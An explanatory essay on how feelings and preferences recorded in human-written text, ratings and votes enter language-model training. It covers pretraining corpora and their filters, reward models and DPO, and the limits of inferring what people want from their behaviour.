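# Human behaviour and emotion in training data, and how language models learn preferences from them

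## What is a human trace, and how does a language model learn from one?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one by training it to predict enormous amounts of writing, most of it produced by people for other people. This writing contains their feelings, opinions and choices as well as facts. Developers then usually train the model further on records of what people liked, such as which of two answers a rater picked or which reply a user marked with a thumbs-up. A *trace* here means any record left by human activity from which someone might infer a feeling or a preference.

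In an invented example, a passenger writes on a travel forum, "Two hours on hold with the airline and then the line dropped. Never booking with them again." Another member replies that the same thing happened to her in March, and that the chat in the airline's app connects you to a person in ten minutes. The complaint has 41 upvotes and the reply has 212.

The words are a linguistic trace, a record of how people on such forums describe a grievance and give advice. The anger is an emotional trace, conveyed almost entirely through the choice of details, since the passenger never writes "I am angry". The votes are a behavioural trace. The 212 people who voted left no words, so we can't tell from the count how many found the tip useful and how many simply shared the grudge. These kinds of trace overlap. "Never booking with them again" is both an outburst and a prediction of what the passenger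 will do.

### Preferences and feelings

Someone prefers A to B if they would rather choose A. A preference therefore compares options, while a desire can have a single object. The passenger's sentence gives a *stated* preference, which is what a person says they want. If the passenger books the same airline a month later, the booking gives a *revealed* preference, which is what their choice suggests they want. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938 to study consumers through their purchases without measuring their satisfaction directly.

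Neither kind of trace automatically shows what the person really prefers. The passenger may have booked only because no other airline flies the route, and the sentence may only reflect how they felt minutes after the line dropped. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models from human judgements, points out that the way an interface displays options influences what people choose, and that preferences change with experience. He also lists indirect signals that developers may collect from users, such as time spent on a page, a closed tab, or a repeated question. A user might repeat a question because the answer was bad or because they became interested.

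Psychologists often describe feelings along two dimensions. *Valence* is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and *arousal* is how intense or activated it is. James Russell's 1980 circumplex model arranges emotions around a circle on these two axes. Fury is unpleasant and high in arousal, gloom is unpleasant and low, delight is pleasant and high, and calm is pleasant and low. The model is simple, but it puts anger and fear close together, even though an angry passenger and a frightened one will write quite different next sentences. Other psychologists therefore prefer discrete categories, such as Paul Ekman's list of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, or add a third dimension for how much in control a person feels.

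### Predicting the next token

Software first cuts text into *tokens*, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training compares this forecast with the token that the writer actually used. The penalty, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

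loss = −ln p(actual next token | text so far)

Suppose the passenger had written "I waited two hours and I am furious", and that "furious" is one token. A model that gave "furious" a probability of 0.3 after the preceding words would have a loss of 1.20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) on that token, compared with 0.51 for a model that gave it 0.6. After each batch of text, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers in the direction that would have lowered the loss.

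The model can learn something about anger from the post without anyone labelling it as angry. Suppose that hostile and good-humoured posts are equally common, and that "furious" follows this phrase in 60% of posts whose earlier sentences are hostile and in none of those whose earlier sentences are good-humoured. The best a model can do if it ignores the earlier sentences is to give "furious" a probability of 0.3 every time. If we count only whether the next word is "furious", its average loss is 0.61 nats. A model that picks up the hostility gives a probability of 0.6 in hostile posts and 0 in good-humoured ones, and its average loss is 0.34 nats. The difference, 0.27 nats, is the information that the writer's mood carries about whether the next word is "furious", and training pushes the model to capture it. Training also pushes the model to pick up the writer's dialect, age, or knowledge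 of airlines, wherever these help it predict the next word.

A low loss does not show how the model tracks the mood. The model could reduce the loss somewhat by counting hostile words or by using an internal direction that corresponds to anger (an *emotion vector*). The loss also does not favour kindness. The most likely continuation of an angry thread is often more anger, and predicting it well lowers the loss.

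### From text predictor to assistant

*Pretraining* is the long first stage, in which the model only predicts text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents it in unusual detail, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data for every stage of that model family. The final pretraining mix has 5.93 trillion tokens, 76.1% of them from web pages. Nearly all the rest come from academic PDFs, code and mathematics.

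Linguistic and emotional traces enter here in bulk, but only after filtering. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion web documents. They cut these to 38.8 billion by removing spam, adult sites, very short pages, repetitive text and languages other than English, then to 9.7 billion by removing duplicates. A classifier then scored each document for quality. Its examples of good text came from collections of chatbot conversations and from ELI5, a set of plain-language explanations from Reddit. A thread full of patient explanations probably scores higher than one full of grievances, although the team did not set out to filter by mood.

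The extraction step mostly loses the votes, because it strips away a page's HTML and keeps the running text. The "212" beside the helpful reply survives, if at all, as a stray number. Some developers also rewrite traces before training on them. For a shorter stage after the main pretraining, the Olmo team used another model, GPT-4o mini, to turn Reddit posts and comments from academically relevant forums into multiple-choice questions. This keeps the facts in an exchange but presumably loses most of its tone.

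Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it gets. Lambert gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush and then continues with text about Jeb Bush, John McCain, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through *post-training* (all the later stages, which turn a text predictor into an assistant), names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

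Post-training usually begins with imitation: developers collect example conversations and train the model on them with the same next-token loss as in pretraining. According to Lambert, early recipes used about 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. Current recipes use around a million or more, and other models write many of the answers. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took about 80,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot, and had the model DeepSeek R1 write new replies.

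In imitation training, developers normally *mask* the prompt, which means that the loss covers the assistant's reply and skips the user's message. This changes what a model can learn from people. During pretraining, a model lowers its loss by predicting the furious passenger's words, whereas in imitation training it does so only by predicting how the example assistant answered them. The passenger's anger is still in the input as a clue, but the model now has to reproduce a way of responding to it.

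### Turning choices into scores

Behavioural traces enter at the next stage. Lambert contrasts two replies to someone panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it. The other first acknowledges that this sounds stressful, then suggests a single practice run. If a rater picks the warmer reply, the click is a behavioural trace about emotional language, and it can shape a model without the rater explaining the choice.

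To learn from many such clicks, developers train a *reward model*, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number per answer. The usual link between numbers and clicks is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers either one is 50%. The probability of preferring the higher-scored answer rises to 73% when the scores differ by 1, and to 88% when they differ by 2. The training loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, which here is the rater's choice. If the reward model scores the warm reply one point above the blunt one, the loss is 0.31 when the rater picks the warm reply and 1.31 when the rater picks the blunt one.

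This formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding five points to every answer changes no prediction, so there is no natural zero above which an answer is good. A chosen answer only has to beat the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. The intensity of a preference is also lost. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) objects that Bradley-Terry gives the probability that one answer wins, but not how much people prefer it. Some raters record intensity on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better", but Lambert notes that developers have often reduced these ratings to a win or loss before training. A figure of 73% can therefore describe a group with mild preferences or one in which a large minority strongly objects.

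A bigger assumption is that human preferences come from a single true reward function. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), r stands for the "latent true reward function representing human preferences". Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, object to conflating costs, rewards and preferences, which have different histories. An engineer minimising a machine's energy use has a cost with a definite best value, but the preferences of a rater who has already compared two hundred answers that day may not be as stable.

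Reinforcement learning then puts the scores to work. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Because the score is only a stand-in for what people want, developers add a penalty for moving far from the model as it stood before this stage. In theory, the best model under this arrangement has a simple form:

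new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(r/β) / Z

β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. With β at 0.5, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by about 7.4. The formula also multiplies by the earlier model's probability, so an answer that model would never have written remains impossible, even if raters would have liked it. Real training only approximates this optimum. Still, the formula suggests that raters' choices reweight habits the model already had from pretraining and imitation, which would explain why evidence about a finished model seldom points to a single stage.

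Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) rearranges the formula so that the reward of an answer equals β times the logarithm of its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one, plus a term in Z. Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel. The remaining term is called the *implicit reward*, and anyone with access to both models' probabilities can calculate it. Suppose β is 0.5, and training has made the preferred answer 2.7 times as probable as before and the rejected one 2.7 times less probable. The implicit rewards then differ by about 1, and Bradley-Terry again gives the preferred answer a 73% chance of being chosen. The human traces DPO learns from are the same pairs of chosen and rejected answers, and its derivation assumes that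 Bradley-Terry describes those pairs well.

A preference dataset may not record any person's preferences. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues built 200,000 pairs in which the chosen answer came from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected answer came from a much smaller one, Qwen 3 0.6B. In the final stage of reinforcement learning, they used rewards from automatic correctness checks and from another language model acting as judge. Human traces still reach such a model through the prompts and through what its teacher models had learned, but if the model shows a preference, we can't assume that human raters chose it.

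### Describing, acting on and having a preference

Researchers who study the finished models use "preference" for at least three different claims.

A model *describes* a preference when it writes about one. It may complete "After two hours on hold, most passengers would rather" with "speak to a person", which is a claim about people. It may also write "I enjoy poetry more than spreadsheets", which attributes a preference to a *persona*, the character it is writing as. Next-token training is enough to produce both sentences, since people have written many like them.

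A model *acts on* a preference when it tends to favour one option in choices that affect what happens in the task, such as which of two jobs it takes or whether it ends a conversation. To test this, a researcher has to offer the options repeatedly, reword them and swap their order, because a tendency that disappears when option B becomes option A was a response to the label. A model can describe a preference without acting on it, such as by saying it loves poetry but always choosing a spreadsheet task instead. The reverse is also possible, since DPO can shift a model's choices without any training sentences about what the model likes.

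A model has a preference in a morally relevant sense if satisfying or frustrating it would be good or bad for the model itself. The loss functions above neither require such preferences nor rule them out. A model's statements about itself are weak evidence either way, because training shapes those too. In Lambert's example of Tülu's conversation format, a user asks how the assistant is doing, and the scripted reply begins "I'm just a computer program, so I don't have feelings". A model trained on the opposite reply would produce that one just as readily.

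## What feelings and behaviour do text corpora record?

The airline thread would be one document in a *corpus*, the body of text that developers collect for training. The corpus would also contain news reports, shop pages, lecture notes and a lot of computer code. How much a model learns about angry passengers, or about the people who help them, depends partly on how much those people write and which of their pages the developers keep.

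### What goes into the mix

Companies rarely publish their training data, so most of the detailed evidence comes from open corpora. Ettinger and colleagues took about three quarters of the tokens in the main Olmo 3 mix from crawled web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs, 6.9% from code on GitHub, 2.6% from mathematical web pages, 0.9% from scientific preprints and 0.04% from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. They had no separate source for novels, reviews or forum threads, so these come mainly from the web crawl.

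Other mixes rely on the web to different degrees. Of the four mixes that *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares, Olmo 3 has the smallest share of general web pages. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a pool of about 23 trillion tokens, counting repeats. Roughly half comes from Nemotron-CC, which combines filtered web pages with synthetic (model-written) text. Much of the rest is code, scientific text and mathematics.

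In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained two small classifiers that sort web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. *DoTA-RAG* (2025) applies these classifiers to 15 million documents from FineWeb, a widely used open web corpus. News articles make up 17.4% of the documents, personal blogs 15.6% and product pages 14.9%. These are shares of documents, so a two-line product page counts as much as a long personal blog post. The labels also come from classifiers trained to reproduce a larger model's labels. That larger model had trouble telling comment sections from discussion forums, so Wettig and colleagues merged the two.

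Different text formats record different things about people. A review gives a judgement with reasons, such as one star for a coat whose zip broke within a week. A forum thread contains disputes, advice and confessions, along with other people's responses to them. News mostly reports what people did, and tends to convey their feelings through quotations that a reporter selected. Fiction is unusual in giving motive and consequence together. A narrator can tell us that a man lied because he was ashamed, and then show what the lie did to his marriage. But the man is invented, and novels seldom show couples who talk things over sensibly.

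The Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, makes it easier to examine individual sources. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 of them, including questions and answers from Stack Exchange, British parliamentary debates since 1918, American court decisions, old books, and transcripts of more than 1.1 million YouTube videos. The collection also has logs of Ubuntu's public chat channels since 2004, and issues and comments from GitHub. A programmer who reports the same bug for the third time may well sound frustrated. Comments and commit messages (the notes that programmers attach to changes in code) are useful records of frustration because they usually appear alongside its cause, and often alongside the fix.

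Licences affect the emotional content of a collection such as the Common Pile. American copyright has expired on books from before 1929, so most of the collection's fiction presumably describes courtship, grief and family quarrels from a century ago or more. Kandpal and colleagues left out Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, because its conversations have no open licence. They kept Stack Exchange answers in the order in which the site shows them, so the order may still reflect a little of how users voted.

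Forum data has also become harder to obtain. *FlexOlmo* (2025) notes that Reddit's 2023 policy change ended free downloads of the Reddit posts in Dolma, an earlier corpus from the Allen Institute. Kandpal and colleagues note that the number of websites blocking AI crawlers rose sharply in mid-2023. In Olmo 3's second training stage, 5.9% of the tokens were still made from Reddit data, but they took the form of the multiple-choice questions described earlier.

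### How emotional is the text?

Researchers have measured this for single words, for short comments and for whole documents.

In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, Dodds and colleagues (2014) collected human ratings of 100,000 individual words from 24 corpora in 10 languages. They were testing the Pollyanna hypothesis, Boucher and Osgood's 1969 proposal that human communication leans positive. The vocabulary leaned positive, rare words about as much as common ones, and ratings of words and their translations were mostly similar. *Positivity of the English language* (2011), an earlier study of English alone, found a similar bias and described it as compatible with negative emotions being more potent and more varied.

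A rating of a single word ignores the sentence around it. "Happy" gets a positive rating even in "not happy", and "two hours on hold" contains no word that most people would find upsetting by itself. A lexicon would therefore miss most of the passenger's anger. Although the finding is good evidence about vocabulary, it is weak evidence about how many posts are angry.

The standard resource for comments is *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), for which people labelled about 58,000 English Reddit comments with 27 emotions or "neutral". *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes it as the largest manually labelled English dataset with such fine categories. The comments date from 2005 to 2019 and have a median length of 12 tokens. They can't be used to measure how emotional Reddit is, because the researchers left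 out forums with a lot of profanity or little emotion and then balanced the sentiment of the rest. *Cross Domain Emotion Recognition using Few Shot Knowledge Transfer* (2021) points out that the classes are still very uneven, with more than 5,000 comments expressing admiration and 96 expressing grief.

The labels are also noisy. Three or five people labelled each comment. According to *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021), at least two of them agreed on some label for 94% of comments, but at least three agreed for only 31%. Missing context explains part of this disagreement. *Emo Pillars* (2025) cites a 2023 analysis by Yang and colleagues in which more labels fitted a comment when readers could not see the conversation around it. Demszky and colleagues' classifier reached an average F1 of 0.46 (F1 combines how many cases a classifier finds with how often its labels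 are right, and 1 is perfect). Five years later, the fine-tuned models in *Emo Pillars* reached only about 0.55.

Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026) come closest to a census of emotion in a pretraining corpus in *Emotion is Not Just a Label*. They ran a set of classifiers over 10 million random documents from RefinedWeb, a large filtered web corpus. The classifiers were trained on 323,776 labelled examples, including tweets, headlines and Reddit posts, to choose among nine categories. They labelled most documents neutral or happy, and smaller numbers as other emotions.

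This is a rough estimate. On test data the combined classifier had an F1 of 0.92 for happiness but 0.76 for anger and 0.66 for disgust, so its counts of anger and disgust are less reliable. It also scored 1.00 for sarcasm, but the sarcastic examples seem to have come from a single Reddit dataset, so the classifier may have learned to recognise that dataset rather than sarcasm. Web pages are also much longer than tweets, so Reichman and colleagues split each document into overlapping windows, classified every window, and gave the whole document the label of the most confident one. One cheerful paragraph could therefore make a long page count as happy. A product page promising "the perfect gift for someone you love" would presumably also count as happy, even if its writer felt no emotion.

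Better classifiers would not remove all of this error, because readers disagree too. In a separate task, Reichman and colleagues showed people passages from old books and asked whether a given emotion was the dominant one. Two people's answers matched 63% of the time.

Different methods can also give different results for the same text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares the BabyLM corpus, a small corpus for training models on roughly as much language as a child encounters, with the corpus behind Google's 2018 model BERT. BabyLM scores as more emotional on a count of emotional words, especially for joy and surprise, but a sentiment classifier rates it as more negative on most of the topics tested. Both results can be true because people use happy words in unhappy stories.

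These studies suggest that web text is mostly mild or pleasant in tone, but a model still trains on many examples of distress. The Olmo 3 mix draws on 3.15 billion web documents, so if only 1% of them expressed anger, the model would train on text from more than 30 million such documents.

### Who and what is missing

Most people who read a forum never write in it. In 2006, the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen gave a rule of thumb that about 90% of users never post and 1% produce most of the content, though the exact figures differ by site. Passengers whose calls went through in two minutes, for example, had little reason to post about it.

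In 2009 Nan Hu, Jie Zhang and Paul Pavlou described the typical distribution of online ratings as J-shaped, with many top scores, some bottom scores and few in between. They argued that this happens because people mostly buy things they expect to like, and because buyers with moderate opinions often don't bother to write a review. Review data therefore contains plenty of delight and outrage but relatively little of "it was fine", which may be the most common reaction to an everyday purchase such as a coat.

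People with their own websites are an unusual group too. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with English pages on which the owners describe themselves. About three quarters belonged to organisations. Among the individuals, the most common occupations were in arts, design, entertainment, sport and media, and the country labels were mostly for the United States and the United Kingdom. Fewer home care workers and lorry drivers probably have such pages, so the pages would record less about how they feel about their jobs.

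Even people who do write leave out much of what others would notice in person. Whisper, a speech recognition model, produced the Common Pile's YouTube transcripts from over 470,000 hours of speech. The transcript of a sentence can be the same whether the speaker was crying or reading from a card. Text also leaves out facial expressions, posture and most silences unless a writer describes them. Novelists do this constantly, but people hardly ever do it in chats, so a model has to infer a bad mood there from short replies and missing greetings.

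### What filters do to the record

In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, a corpus of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least 3 karma (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes). *Know thy corpus!* (2020) compares OpenWebText, a public reconstruction, with ukWaC, a general crawl of British sites. OpenWebText contains more forums, opinion columns and political blogs, while ukWaC has more advertising and shopping pages. The karma rule removed much of the commercial text, but it also favoured subjects that people like to argue about.

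Google's C4 corpus, from the same year, used a cruder rule that dropped every page containing any word from a public list of obscene and sexual terms. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues estimated the dialect of documents statistically and found that the rule removed about 42% of those in African American English, 32% in Hispanic-aligned English and 6% in White American English. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were also especially likely to be removed. Such a rule deletes much of the language that people use when they are in pain, and it drops a page whether the listed word appears in an insult, a joke between friends or a support group's discussion of abuse.

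Later developers used examples of good text to train classifiers to recognise it. For GPT-3, the examples were Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. Lucy and colleagues cite a study of high school newspapers in which this kind of filter favoured writing from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. They also tested ten filters. When they removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages under a Wikipedia-trained classifier, the filter removed 20% of pages from people who described themselves as "momma". The same cut under a classifier trained on Reddit links removed 31% of home inspectors' pages. When they kept only the top 10% under the Reddit classifier, 43% of game developers' pages remained.

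The filters favoured the writing of individuals over the edited prose of organisations, contrary to what Lucy and colleagues had expected. A set of simple rules about length, repetition and symbols removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages, and the other filters also favoured individuals. Organisations often have short, repetitive pages full of product names. However, three of the five model-based quality filters removed casual blogs at well above the average rate. The filters for English also affected people unevenly. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe, partly because the Eastern Asian pages often mix languages.

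More recent classifiers use language models to define quality. Wettig and colleagues studied two of them. FineWeb-Edu imitates Llama 3 70B's ratings of how educational a page is, and DCLM-fasttext selects text that resembles a reference collection consisting mostly of GPT-4 conversations. Both increase the share of question-and-answer forums, tutorials, knowledge articles and academic writing, but DCLM-fasttext keeps far more comment sections and creative writing. The choice of classifier therefore affects how much banter, boasting and invented dialogue a model is trained on, even if its developers don't consider emotion.

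Wettig and colleagues also trained models with a billion parameters on each selection. Compared with unfiltered text, FineWeb-Edu raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks from 51.6% to 54.2%, and DCLM-fasttext raised it to 55.1%. But the filtered models were worse at predicting held-out text. Their perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, rose from 12.1 to 14.7 with FineWeb-Edu and 14.0 with DCLM-fasttext. FineWeb-Edu also lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, from 57.5% to 56.0%. The mixture they predicted would work best for HellaSwag had more tutorials and more pages about homes, hobbies, fashion and beauty. These results suggest that filtering for educational value removes some of what a model could learn about ordinary life, though the models are small and the best mixture may change with size.

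Such filters can remove most of a corpus. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the web text of OLMo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor, was the top 10% of an already cleaned corpus, as ranked by a classifier. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues replaced the single cutoff with a sliding scale, in one example dropping the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and repeating the top 5% seven times. Under such a scale, a passenger's complaint about an airline refund could be dropped while a high-scoring explanation of refunds is repeated seven times. They also gave more weight to science, mathematics and software, because small test models trained on such mixes did better on benchmarks.

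### How much of the web do people still write?

Since late 2022, the web has also contained a growing amount of text from language models. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, the archive behind most open corpora. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026 (95% credible interval: 22.9% to 24.4%). The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, then by 8.1 points a year.

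AI detectors make mistakes in both directions, so the raw share of flagged pages would be misleading. The basic correction is

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

If a detector flags 10% of pages, wrongly flags 5% of human pages and catches 90% of AI pages, the true share of AI pages is about 6%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, with separate error rates for different languages and kinds of site. They estimated false positives partly from snapshots taken before 2022, when there was almost no AI text. The main weakness is that error rates may have changed since then, as human and AI writing influence each other. The statistical model allows for some change, but nobody has a certain record of who wrote each page.

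The increase in AI text is uneven. Visokay and colleagues put its share at 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It is 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on American university and government sites. The share is 27.5% among the least-linked sites and 11.6% among the most-linked. AI text is therefore more common among the small business, local club and personal sites where one might otherwise look for ordinary people writing about their own lives.

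Visokay and colleagues cite two other estimates, which measure different things. An audit of American newspapers found AI use in about 9% of articles from summer 2025. An analysis by the firm Graphite found that the AI share of new English articles stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. Even when the share among new pages is level, the overall share keeps growing if new pages have a higher AI share than old ones.

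Older crawls contain less of this text. Olmo 3's web data stops at the end of 2024, and working back from the growth rates, the share was about 16% for English-only pages in January 2025. Most of its 104 snapshots are older, so the share in its raw data should be lower. Filtering may raise the share again, because the classifier's examples of good text include chatbot conversations, so chatbot-written pages might score well.

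These figures also combine pages that a model wrote from scratch with pages that it only revised. If the passenger had asked a chatbot to tidy up the complaint, the two hours on hold would still have happened, but the chatbot might have chosen the details that showed the anger.

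## How can predicting text teach a model what people want?

A corpus records what people wrote and did, but a reader has to infer what they wanted. In machine learning, this kind of inference is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. In the inverse problem, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, a program observes behaviour and searches for a reward function (a rule that scores outcomes) that would explain it.

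Even if people always chose what was best for them, the answer would not be unique. A reward of zero for everything makes all actions equally good, so it fits any behaviour. Early methods dealt with this by looking for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. People also make mistakes, so most later work assumes that they choose better options more often but not always:

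P(option) = exp(β × reward of the option) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all options

Here β measures how reliably someone picks the better option. It is unrelated to the penalty β in the earlier post-training formulas. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula that developers use for reward models.

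### What choices leave open

Suppose a traveller books airline A for 73 of 100 trips and airline B for the other 27. The odds are 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so

β × (reward of A − reward of B) ≈ 1

The data determine only the product of β and the reward gap. The traveller may have a β of 1 and a gap of 1, or a β of 0.1 and a gap of 10. In the second case she cares far more about flying with A but chooses far more carelessly. A β of −1 and a gap of −1 also fit, which would mean that she prefers B but tends to choose what she likes less. This could happen if the booking site lists A first and she usually clicks the first result. Observing a million more trips would only give a more precise estimate of the 73%.

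Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. This is true even if the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help.

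Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out silly ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. One silly explanation is that the traveller wants nothing and just acts as she does, and another is that she wants to perform exactly the actions she performs. Both need a program barely longer than a description of her behaviour. Reversing both the reward and the planner in a sensible explanation also produces an equally good fit, from a program of about the same length.

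A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify her biases. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently with a larger effect for chocolate than for wine. An account of what those people wanted would have to include such details. This part of the argument is qualitative. Program length also depends on the programming language, so the result about simplicity holds only for languages that are "reasonable" in a sense Armstrong and Mindermann define. But the basic point, that we can't tell from behaviour alone which parts of it are mistakes, doesn't depend on that result.

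Researchers usually respond by adding assumptions or other kinds of evidence. If we assume that the traveller would rather pay less, we can find the sign of β by raising A's fare. She will book A less often if β is positive and more often if it is negative. The fare difference at which she books each airline half the time then measures her preference in money, whatever the size of β. Researchers have also inferred preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. In 2020 Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan proposed a common framework for different kinds of evidence. It treats a correction, an instruction or even the decision to switch a robot off as a choice from a set of options, so all of them can inform the same estimate. But the framework assumes that these choices are noisily rational, which rules out a negative β from the start.

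Armstrong and Mindermann accept that assumptions can narrow the answer. They call these assumptions *normative* because they concern what counts as a reasonable want or a mistake. People must share many of them, they note, since we often agree about what someone else wants. Text may be a good place to learn them. A friend of the traveller might write, "She hates that airline, she just clicks whatever comes up first." Novels, advice columns and court decisions contain many such judgements. A model that learns to predict them could learn how people usually interpret one another, including their usual mistakes.

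### Inferring the writer

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that predicting text well requires some inference about whoever wrote it. He uses a standard philosophical picture in which people form intentions from their beliefs and desires, and some of those intentions lead them to write. These beliefs and desires affect a whole document, so early evidence of them helps to predict the rest. For example, a writer who expresses one unusual belief about a subject probably holds other unusual beliefs about it.

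Andreas used an invented encyclopedia to show that a model can learn to represent authors' beliefs by predicting text. A third of the encyclopedia's authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and a third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each of the 10,000 articles contained ten statements by one author, with no label for the kind of author. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the text. Of the articles the network generated, 31% were consistent with the first kind of author, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the third. A linear classifier identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first kind of author, it produced that author's statements 89% of the time.

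The network had learned to keep each article consistent, although the encyclopedia as a whole contradicted itself. It has no single account of the invented world, and its output matches a particular author's beliefs only once something indicates which author's writing to continue.

As an example from real text, Andreas cites a 2017 experiment by Alec Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable, and its value predicted a positive or negative rating with 92% accuracy. Fixing the unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. This is a fairly direct case of a model learning a preference from text, since a review is mostly someone's attitude to a product and their reasons for it.

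The evidence about broader goals is weaker. TruthfulQA is a set of questions whose most common answer online is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered about 38% of them truthfully. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of these prompts supplied the answers, so the model must already have had some of the relevant knowledge. But 42% of the answers were still wrong with the Professor Smith prompt, and part of the gain may come from its description of his wish to answer truthfully, which is close to an instruction.

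Andreas acknowledges that the experiments reveal only narrow aspects of belief and desire, all in English, and that his account of why people write leaves out emotion. Some of his illustrations come from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions, so they can't show what pretraining does by itself.

### A reward function in the logits?

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that any model trained on next-token prediction already contains a reward function, and that anyone can calculate it from the model's *logits*, the raw scores it converts into next-token probabilities.

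Their derivation treats writing as a series of choices, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. They assume the writer is noisily rational and chooses each token with probability proportional to exp(Q/α). Q is the token's long-run value, meaning its own reward plus the reward still available from the rest of the text. α is the amount of noise, equivalent to 1/β in the traveller's formula. A language model converts logits into probabilities in the same way, with the logit in place of Q.

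One method of inverse reinforcement learning searches for the values of Q that make the writer's actual choices as probable as possible. Pretraining searches for the logits that make the writer's actual tokens as probable as possible. These are the same problem, so the trained model's logits are also a solution for Q. To get the reward for a single token, Li and colleagues subtract the value of the situation it leads to:

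reward of a token = Q(token) − V(text including that token)

V(text) = α × ln(sum of exp(Q/α) over all possible next tokens)

When we add up these rewards over a complete answer, all the V terms cancel except the one for the prompt:

reward of an answer = α × ln P(answer | prompt) + V(prompt)

V(prompt) cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt, as Z does in DPO, so the reward function ranks answers by how probable the model finds them. Suppose α is 1 and one answer is four times as probable as another. Their rewards differ by ln 4, or 1.39, and Bradley-Terry converts this difference into an 80% chance that people prefer the more probable answer. The derivation is sound, but the 80% only restates the 4 to 1 odds that the model already gave the two answers.

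*Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives a similar equivalence for imitation training on example answers, and *LC-ERD* (2026) repeats the argument about logits and builds on it. But whether the probability of a text is a good guide to what people want depends on who wrote the training data. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), notes that the proof assumes near-optimal demonstrations by experts. That assumption might be reasonable for a collection of worked solutions by good mathematicians, but it is much less reasonable for a web crawl, where a reply may be common because it is quick to type or because a company posted it ten thousand times.

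Assuming that writers are noisily rational also hides the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, because it implies that whatever writers often write must be what they value. This is close to the silly explanation that the traveller wants to do exactly what she does.

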